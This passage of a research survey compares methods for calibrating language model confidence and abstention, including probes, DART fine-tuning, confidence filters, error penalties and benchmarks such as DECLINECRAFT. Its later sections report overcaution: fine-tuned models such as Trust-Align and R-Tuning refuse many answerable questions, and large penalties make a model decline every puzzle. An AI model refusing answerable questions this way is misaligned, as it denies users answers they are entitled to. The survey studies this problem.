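The two tests were GPQA and science questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each test was run on three models, with probes that read the activations either before or after the answer, which gave 12 settings. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ordinary probe in 11 settings, and unlearning did in 10. The gains came mainly from lower ECE, since AUROC fell in six settings with dropout and in eight with unlearning. Dropout could also make a probe too cautious. On a test where Phi-4 was right 97.9% of the time, dropout raised ECE from 0.065 to 0.267 for the probe that read activations before the answer.

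Hager and colleagues then tried ambiguity instead of a weakened model. They trained probes on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with human labels for ambiguity, and used each question's predicted clarity as the confidence in its answer. These probes outperformed the ordinary ones in eight settings and did worse in all four that involved Phi-4. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary probe, then the ambiguity probe.

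| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, before answer | AUROC, before answer | ECE, after answer | AUROC, after answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GPQA | 24.7% | 0.728 → 0.502 | 0.550 → 0.552 | 0.551 → 0.350 | 0.685 → 0.435 |
| Gemma, GPQA | 32.3% | 0.667 → 0.134 | 0.466 → 0.558 | 0.610 → 0.384 | 0.486 → 0.549 |
| Phi-4, GPQA | 55.1% | 0.250 → 0.429 | 0.502 → 0.517 | 0.399 → 0.405 | 0.591 → 0.510 |
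| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 36.6% | 0.565 → 0.330 | 0.558 → 0.598 | 0.455 → 0.287 | 0.741 → 0.559 |
| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 52.6% | 0.448 → 0.290 | 0.467 → 0.451 | 0.406 → 0.356 | 0.732 → 0.684 |
| Phi-4, MMLU-Pro | 68.0% | 0.106 → 0.272 | 0.636 → 0.558 | 0.261 → 0.265 | 0.683 → 0.576 |

A general drop in confidence would explain many of the improvements in ECE. This is an inference, because the paper does not report average confidence. If a probe is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals the model's accuracy plus the ECE. By that estimate, the average confidence of Llama's pre-answer probe fell from about 97% to 75% on GPQA and from 93% to 70% on MMLU-Pro. Lower confidence was bound to reduce ECE because Llama was usually wrong, but AUROC changed little. The confidence of Gemma's pre-answer probe seems to have dropped further. Its ECEs of 0.134 on GPQA and 0.290 on MMLU-Pro would fit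 an average confidence of roughly 20% on both tests, which is fairly close to Gemma's accuracy on GPQA but far too low for MMLU-Pro.

Phi-4 does not fit this explanation. Its figures suggest that its confidence before answering rose from about 80% to 95% or more. That would be reasonable for an ambiguity detector, since most science exam questions are clear, but Phi-4 still got many of them wrong.

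A general lowering of confidence would not explain the results measured after the answer either. Reducing every confidence by the same proportion leaves AUROC unchanged, but AUROC fell in five of those six settings. The ordinary probe had at least learned from a few wrong answers, whereas the ambiguity labels describe only the question.

A constant baseline that gave the model's accuracy as its confidence for every question would have a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.219 for Gemma on GPQA. The ambiguity probe got its best score, 0.257, in that setting, and it did worse than the baseline in all 12 settings. Dropout beat the baseline in two settings. A developer without hard questions would not know the accuracy in advance, so the baseline is not a practical alternative, but the comparison shows how little information the probes gave about individual answers.

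Hager and colleagues conclude that ambiguity and low confidence are too dissimilar for a probe to generalise from one to the other. But part of the failure to generalise may come from the change of format and subject, because the ambiguity probes were trained on open-ended general-knowledge questions and the other probes on multiple-choice questions like those in the tests.

Probes do much better at estimating whether a question has an answer. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on questions paired with passages, some of which lacked the answer. One probe's training data kept those passages and the other's left them blank. They then adjusted both probes' probabilities using the same labelled examples. For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension set, keeping the passages gave an AUROC of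 0.947 and a Brier score of 0.088, compared with 0.923 and 0.106 for blanks. The adjustment could correct the level of confidence but not the poorer ranking learned from obviously incomplete examples.

These scores measure whether the passage contains the answer, not whether the model answers correctly. When Zhang and colleagues used the probes to withhold Qwen's answers, the probe trained with passages scored 4.0 points higher overall than the one trained with blanks, but also let through more answers to unanswerable questions.

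### Fine-tuning along ambiguity directions

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) used ambiguity to guide the training of the model itself. Like Itai and colleagues, they computed directions from pairs of nearly identical sentences. For example, "John and Anna are married" is ambiguous because they may have different spouses, and adding "to each other" removes the ambiguity. The 907 training pairs covered four kinds of ambiguity: word meaning, sentence structure, the scope of words such as "not" and "many", and meaning that depends on context.

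The researchers took one direction from each category. They chose the layer where adding these directions changed the model's judgement of ambiguity most selectively, affecting ambiguous sentences more than clear ones.

Their method, Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning (DART), fine-tunes the model to answer questions while discouraging changes that don't lie along the four directions. The loss for each example is

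$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\bigl\|(I-P)(h-h_0)\bigr\|^2$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer, and abstention is never a training target. The second term penalizes the change from the original model's activations, $h_0$, to those of the model in training, $h$, except for the part along the ambiguity directions, which $P$ picks out. The weight $\lambda$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. When $\lambda$ is 0.9, the task loss has a weight of only 0.1 and the penalty dominates, while at 0.2 the model mostly learns the answer.

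The next table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA. Smooth ECE is a version of ECE that doesn't depend on how researchers group the answers, and F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Version | Smooth ECE | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Steering with an ambiguity direction | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
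| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning alone achieved 92% of DART's reduction in calibration error. The ambiguity directions lowered the error by a further 0.037, and by 0.046 compared with random directions, so they seem to contribute. DART's answers were slightly worse than those from ordinary fine-tuning.

DART does not require ambiguous training questions, but the AmbigQA experiment used them. All three fine-tuned versions learned from 5,000 AmbigQA questions, and a question with two readings had two target answers, each with half the weight. A model does best on such a question by splitting its probability between the two answers. This training resembles query injection with a different target, and it may have contributed to the fall from 0.543 to 0.127. But fine-tuning may also have taught the model to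 give the short answers that exact-match grading requires, and the study has no version trained only on clear questions for comparison.

The experiments on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, separate the effect of the directions from that of the training data, because Nikas and colleagues fine-tuned on 5,000 ordinary MMLU questions. Ordinary fine-tuning again reduced the 70B model's overconfidence, and DART reduced it further. Random directions also improved on the original model, but less than the ambiguity directions. DART's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions held across models of different families and sizes. They did not try directions for difficulty or missing knowledge, which might work as well or better.

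Developers can also improve calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number, which developers choose using labelled questions so that confidence better matches accuracy. This and three similar methods substantially reduced the 70B model's calibration error without changing any of its answers.

Combining them with ordinary fine-tuning or DART often further improved AUC-EURO, which measures how useful the confidence is for decisions. The other six models showed the same pattern. The gain from steering remained after rescaling only in the 70B model. The significance tests after rescaling compare each method with the original model, not DART with ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the ambiguity directions still add any benefit.

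All these results use token probabilities. When the models stated their confidence as a number, it was much less well calibrated, and the gains from training were generally smaller.

### When several answers are right

Measuring calibration requires a rule for which answers are right, and for ambiguous questions the choice of rule can reverse the result. Suppose 70% of the people who ask where the new Fallout game takes place mean *Fallout 76*. A model that answers "Appalachia" with 70% confidence is calibrated across everyone who asks. If a test accepts only the most common answer, it always marks this answer right, and the model looks underconfident. A developer who corrects the apparent underconfidence will push the model's confidence towards 100%.

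*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) shows this effect in a small simulation. For one of three groups of points, 70% of the simulated annotators chose one label and 30% chose another, but the calibration data kept only the majority label, as is standard. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against the majority labels, but increased it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against individual annotators' labels.

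The same problem occurs with real disagreement. In ChaosNLI, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another in each example. Temperature scaling the RoBERTa-Large classifier with majority labels left an ECE of 10.55% against individual judgements. Using the full distribution of judgements reduced it to 3.22%, and using one randomly chosen judgement per example gave 2.82%. Developers may therefore need only one label per question, provided they don't first discard the minority view. However, these classifiers choose from three fixed labels, so the figures may not carry over to models that write their own answers.

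Accepting every plausible answer can instead make an accurate model look unsure. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" count as right. A model that gives each answer a probability of 50% will always be right but will look unsure. Across six uncertainty scores, they found that error prediction was better on clear questions than on ambiguous ones.

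But ambiguity doesn't reliably raise these scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, each of the six scores separated ambiguous from clear AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55. This may be partly because the models tend to settle on one reading. Goloburda and colleagues also found that when a clear question has many right answers, uncertainty rises even on correct ones. In some models, stated confidence detected ambiguity better than scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated answers.

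Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to correct for ambiguity by training one error predictor for clear questions, $E_u$, and another for ambiguous ones, $E_a$. A separate model estimates the chance $\hat{a}$ that a question is ambiguous, and the combined prediction is

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u + \hat{a}\,E_a$$

They scored this with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a system rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects all the wrong ones first. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the correction raised the ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. With all six scores combined, it rose only from 0.555 to 0.571.

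Ambiguity probably accounts for only part of the gain. Using human ambiguity labels instead of the estimate gave 0.471 for semantic entropy, better than no correction but worse than the estimate. The estimate may help partly because it draws on other signs of error. On TriviaQA, it raised the ratio for the weakest of the six scores from 0.204 to 0.568, while the ambiguity labels gave 0.196.

The study also included versions of Llama and Qwen that other researchers had fine-tuned to represent several plausible answers. The errors of these fine-tuned models were only slightly easier to predict than those of the original models, and the fine-tuned models still benefited from the correction.

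A model can also list several answers with a confidence for each. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR in this way and trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs and on medical cases with incomplete information. In one example, the model gives tuberculosis a confidence of 0.4, and pneumonia and bronchitis 0.3 each. If only one diagnosis can be right, the model's confidence that the list contains it is 100%. If several can be right, the paper's formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 71%. The same list of confidences can therefore be well or badly calibrated, depending on whether its answers exclude one another.

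Puri and colleagues report that models trained to give lists were better calibrated on the list as a whole than models trained to give one answer. On the medical cases, the lists also contained more correct diagnoses, averaging 0.77, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from the model trained with single-answer RLCR. But the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for one answer from the single-answer model.

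## Comparison with confidence filters and error penalties

A developer can also reduce wrong answers without flawed questions. A confidence filter leaves the model unchanged and withholds its low-confidence answers. An error penalty changes the training reward so that a wrong answer scores lower than "I don't know". Both methods deal directly with how often the model is right, so query injection should be judged against them if its purpose is better calibration.

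### Four confidence filters

The simplest filter uses the probability of the answer's tokens. To set its threshold, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, had each model answer questions with known answers. They then chose the threshold $p^*$ that minimised

$$\sum_{\text{right answers}} \mathbb{1}(p < p^*) + \sum_{\text{wrong answers}} \mathbb{1}(p \ge p^*)$$

The filter's total errors are the right answers it would withhold plus the wrong answers it would release. Because the two mistakes count equally, the threshold that minimizes this total for a calibrated model would be about 0.5. A larger penalty for releasing wrong answers raises this threshold.

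A second kind of filter samples several answers to the same question and uses their agreement as the confidence score. If a model answers "Appalachia" seven times and "Boston" three times, its confidence in "Appalachia" is 0.7. Feng and colleagues set the threshold for this score on labelled questions too. Exact matching can underestimate agreement when a model words the same answer in different ways.

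Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning. If $p_g$ is the share of answers in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

The entropy is 0.61 for the seven-to-three split and 0 if all ten answers agree. The filter withholds answers when the entropy is above a threshold. A developer can again choose this threshold using labelled questions. However, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that methods based on agreement can miss consistent errors. For example, a model that overlooks one of the garden's two lengths might answer "96 square metres" every time.

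Conformal abstention starts from an acceptable error rate $\alpha$. With $n$ labelled questions, the usual conformal rule picks the lowest confidence threshold for which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers released} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the filter may release at most 49 wrong answers to those questions. The expected rate of released errors on new questions from the same source is then at most 5%. Terven and colleagues note that this limit differs from the error rate among released answers. A system that answers a tenth of the questions could meet the 5% limit with half its answers wrong.

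Trained abstention sometimes beats filters. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned three older models to replace their wrong answers with an abstention message, and tested them on four sets of questions. Fine-tuning led to more correct decisions about when to abstain than the agreement filter in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In three others, the fine-tuned model made no meaningful decisions, for example because it almost always abstained.

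### Filters on ambiguous questions

In 2023, Cole and colleagues tested confidence filters on ambiguous questions with Google's PaLM model. Their prompts showed the model how to state one reading of a question before answering it. They sampled ten answers and measured how many matched the answer the model gave without random sampling. The last column of the table shows the largest share of questions the model could answer while staying at least 80% accurate.

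| Questions and model | Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, PaLM | Token probability | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| Clear, PaLM | Agreement | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| Ambiguous, PaLM | Token probability | 0.731 | 0.316 | 17.4% |
| Ambiguous, PaLM | Agreement | 0.821 | 0.120 | 26.2% |
| Ambiguous, PaLM with instruction training | Token probability | 0.698 | 0.356 | 27.3% |
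| Ambiguous, PaLM with instruction training | Agreement | 0.794 | 0.137 | 52.9% |

Agreement made little difference to coverage on clear questions but a large difference on ambiguous ones. Five samples gave most of the benefit, with PaLM reaching 24.3% coverage on the ambiguous questions. An answer counted as correct if it fit any reading of the question, so a high score does not mean that the model chose the reading the user intended.

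Such filters rarely detect ambiguity because, as Goloburda and colleagues later found, models mostly stick to one interpretation. An agreement filter may therefore release a consistent answer about *Fallout 76* without indicating that the question could refer to another game. Even when it withholds an answer, it can't generate a question to clarify which game the user meant.

### Training Qwen3-14B or filtering its answers

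Terven and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to compare trained abstention with confidence filters on short factual questions, all of which had reference answers. A right answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong answer scored $-\tau$, and an abstention scored 0, where $\tau$ is a threshold. This is Chow's rule on another scale, so answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above $\tau$.

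The researchers first trained the model by reinforcement learning on 504 TriviaQA questions, with thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 stated in the prompts. They tried four versions, which differed in how many sampled replies the training compared at once and whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three. In one version, the reward always used 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt gave. They ran each version with three random seeds.

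For the filter, they left the model unchanged and asked it to judge each of its answers as true or false. They took the difference $z$ between the model's raw scores for the words "True" and "False" and converted it to a probability:

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$$

They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on 500 labelled questions. They also added a small set of weights, called a "selector", to make the same true-or-false judgement. They trained it on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong, and then rescaled its scores in the same way.

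The table gives averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. NQ-Open consists of real Google searches.

| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong among answers | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed penalty | −0.027 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −0.077 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
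| Reinforcement learning, best version | 0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Filter before rescaling | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Filter after rescaling | 0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Selector | 0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the rescaled filter and made fewer errors. Its score was 0.018 higher (99% confidence interval 0.010 to 0.026). When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to refit the filter's rescaling, the score did not improve. The selector must therefore have learned new signs of a wrong answer.

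Reinforcement learning did much better than the prompt alone, but even its best version scored below the rescaled filter. The differences between the four versions changed direction from one random seed to another, so the study doesn't show which design is best. These results don't rule out a benefit from error penalties, since in an earlier phase with a different training recipe, a penalty raised Qwen3-14B's TriviaQA score by 0.17 compared with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

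The selector also took less time to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total on one machine, plus 1.8 hours to prepare the candidate answers, while the 12 reinforcement learning runs took 23.7 hours. However, the selector learned from about four times as many questions, and it adds a scoring step to every answer.

The methods responded very differently to the unseen thresholds. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only 2.0 percentage points in the best reinforcement learning version and 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty. The share fell from 40.9% to 20.9% for the selector, and from 40.2% to 0.1% for the rescaled filter, which answered two of 2,000 questions, both correctly.

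The reinforcement learning models thus seem to have learned a general level of caution, with little ability to adjust it. Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty in how training compares replies. If all the sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers their rewards equally, and subtracting their average reward removes the effect. The size of the penalty matters only when the sampled replies include both answers and abstentions.

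No method transferred well to NQ-Open, where always abstaining would have scored higher than any of them. The selector's confidence was still better than the filter's, with an AUROC of 0.787 versus 0.648 and a Brier score of 0.172 versus 0.237. But 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, far too many for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Better calibration on a new kind of question therefore does not guarantee that a filter is accurate enough to use.

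Strict grading explains some of these errors. The automatic grader required an exact match with a reference answer, and a human check of 150 replies found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong. Correcting those labels barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. It raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

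### Penalising wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first tested whether a warning in the prompt could replace training. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

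The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. They never abstained on 1,273 medical exam questions, although they got between 6% and 36% of them wrong. The exception was GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100.

The result is a poor guide to current models, because some of them abstained readily in Moon's experiment and in *EarthRecord* when the prompt offered abstention as an option. Getting them to abstain at the right rate is harder, since the stated threshold had little effect in Moon's experiment.

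Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, as TruthRL does, but varied its size. They trained six copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 points, and the other scores were the same as in the prompts.

The copy with no penalty got 83.7% of the puzzles right and, judging by its scores under different penalties, about 16% wrong. The copy with a penalty of 5 got 65.9% right and about 0.6% wrong, which is about 18 percentage points fewer right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones. Declining at random would have lost about five right answers for every wrong one avoided, so the more cautious copy must have learned which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

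Large penalties made training fragile. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it declined about 90% of the easy puzzles partway through training before settling at about 10%.

Each penalty also produces a separate model with its own level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each puzzle from the most cautious working model to less cautious ones until one answered. This answered 88.1% of puzzles correctly, with an average of 2.2 attempts, but wrong answers rose to 11.5%.

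Asking one copy repeatedly worked better. The copy with a penalty of 1 answered 77.5% of the puzzles correctly on the first attempt. When the researchers gave it each puzzle up to 64 times until it answered, it got 92.5% right and about 7% wrong. It had therefore often abstained on puzzles it could solve on another try.

The study compares these methods with majority voting but not with a confidence filter on the copy trained without a penalty. The filter and selector performed well in the Qwen3-14B study, so it is unclear whether these gains required training with a penalty.

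### Moving along a trade-off or improving it

Making a system more or less willing to answer, with no other change, only moves it along a trade-off. For example, raising a filter's threshold withholds more wrong answers but also more right ones. To improve the trade-off, the system must decline more unanswerable questions without declining more answerable ones, or answer more answerable questions without making up more answers. This requires better information about which questions it can answer. The selector's results on TriviaQA are an example of such an improvement.

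*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured both sides of the trade-off with 1,000 questions about Minecraft. The 700 answerable questions rely on wiki pages from before April 2025, and the 300 unanswerable ones concern later additions to the game. The models could use their own knowledge and five retrieved passages from the older pages. To count as a correct abstention, a response had to state that information was missing, so claiming that a new item didn't exist did not count.

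Across 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting, retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4% and the share of answerable questions attempted from 90.6% to 97.3%. Letting the models request up to two more rounds of passages lowered correct abstention to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy.

Thakur and colleagues also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The two Trust-Align models were trained to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise decline, using examples of preferred and rejected replies. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained partly on the unanswerable problems in SUM.

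| Model | Correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on all answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% after training | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% after training | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% after training | 49.1% → 44.9% |

Trust-Align 3B's base model attempted about 98% of the answerable questions, according to a calculation from the published accuracy figures. If that model had declined at random until it attempted 43.6%, its correct abstentions would have risen to about 71%. The training did better than that, but many of the new refusals were mistakes, since the base model had an accuracy of 43.2% on the 395 answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined.

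The test also accepted answers from a model's own knowledge, unlike the one Trust-Align was designed for. This difference explains only part of the over-refusal, because the retrieved passages included the relevant one for 91% of the answerable questions. A model that followed Trust-Align's rule perfectly could still have attempted about that share of them.

Abstain-R1's result depends heavily on its prompt. With the same prompt template, the base model correctly abstained on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Correct abstention rose by 52 points in total, and the template accounts for 40 of them. Training added the other 12 and reduced attempts at answerable questions by only 2.8 points.

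Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved all three models along the trade-off without improving it, because other models achieved similar combinations of the two rates. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's rate of correct abstention while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions. However, many of those other models are much larger. Abstain-R1 probably did improve the trade-off relative to its own base model with the same prompt.

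### Refusal training with retrieved documents

Retrieved documents can also cause over-refusal. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a model that can give the end date of the 2022 Winter Olympics on its own, but may say "I don't know" if the retrieved passage is about a new bobsleigh event at those Games.

The researchers measured calibration by sampling 16 answers and using agreement among them as the confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of English questions, the Brier score, excluding refusals, was 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant documents and 0.026 with one helpful and nine irrelevant ones. A confidence threshold that works when retrieval succeeds may therefore be wrong when retrieval fails.

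Zhou and colleagues then compared two kinds of fine-tuning. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to decline questions it gets wrong, made over-refusal worse. In-context fine-tuning reduced over-refusal by including helpful and irrelevant documents in the training examples. It trained the model to refuse only when neither its own knowledge nor the documents supplied the answer. Better refusals did not necessarily improve calibration or accuracy.

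### Combining filters with trained abstention

A developer can use trained abstention to catch flawed questions and then apply a filter to the remaining answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 100 were contradictory and the model answered 630 of the others correctly and 270 wrongly. Suppose that a filter withholds 200 of those wrong answers and 50 of the right ones, but misses the contradictions because the model answers them confidently. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the average scores are:

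- −0.18 with trained refusal of the contradictory questions alone
- 0.07 with the filter alone
- 0.37 with both.

The developer should set the filter's threshold after the abstention training, because fine-tuning can change a model's confidence. The labelled questions should also resemble those that users will ask, or the threshold may fail as it did on NQ-Open. The developer could also include flawed questions in a selector's training data and mark every definite answer to them as wrong, though Terven and colleagues did not test this.

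When a model uses retrieval, a filter can also help correct over-refusal. Zhou and colleagues measured a refusal-trained model's uncertainty and how it changed when documents were added. They used both to choose between answering with the documents, answering without them and abstaining. They report that this improved overall answer quality.

The table compares the main methods, including the reward for accurate confidence that Damani and colleagues tested.

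| Method | What it needs | Uncertainty it addresses | Can the threshold change after training? | Calibration | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability filter | Access to probabilities, labelled questions | Doubt about the answer | Yes | Much worse on ambiguous questions in Cole and colleagues' test | Depends on the threshold |
| Agreement filter | Several samples per question, labelled questions | Doubt about the answer, and ambiguity if the samples differ | Yes | ECE of 0.10 on clear questions and 0.12 on ambiguous ones for PaLM | Depends on the threshold |
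| Semantic entropy | Several samples and a way to group meanings | Same as agreement | Yes | Not a probability until rescaled | Depends on the threshold |
| Conformal abstention | A confidence score, labelled questions from the same source | Whatever the score detects | Yes, by recalculating it | Limits released errors but doesn't calibrate the score | No limit |
| Learned selector | Thousands of answers marked right or wrong | Doubt about the answer | Yes | Better than the filter on two datasets in Terven and colleagues' study | Answered more TriviaQA questions than the filter, with fewer errors |
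| Error penalty in training | Questions with checkable answers | Doubt about the answer | Barely, in the Qwen3-14B study | Rarely measured | Total with a penalty of 20 in Mohamadi and colleagues' study |
| Reward for accurate confidence | Questions with checkable answers | Doubt about the answer | Yes, using the stated confidence | ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.21 on new question sets | None in training, since the model always answers |
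| R-Tuning | Questions sorted by whether the model gets them right | Missing knowledge | Not directly | Better refusal may not improve it | Worse with retrieved documents in Zhou and colleagues' study |
| Query injection | Flawed questions and similar sound ones | Flaws in the question | Not directly | No before-and-after test on answerable questions | From slight to severe |
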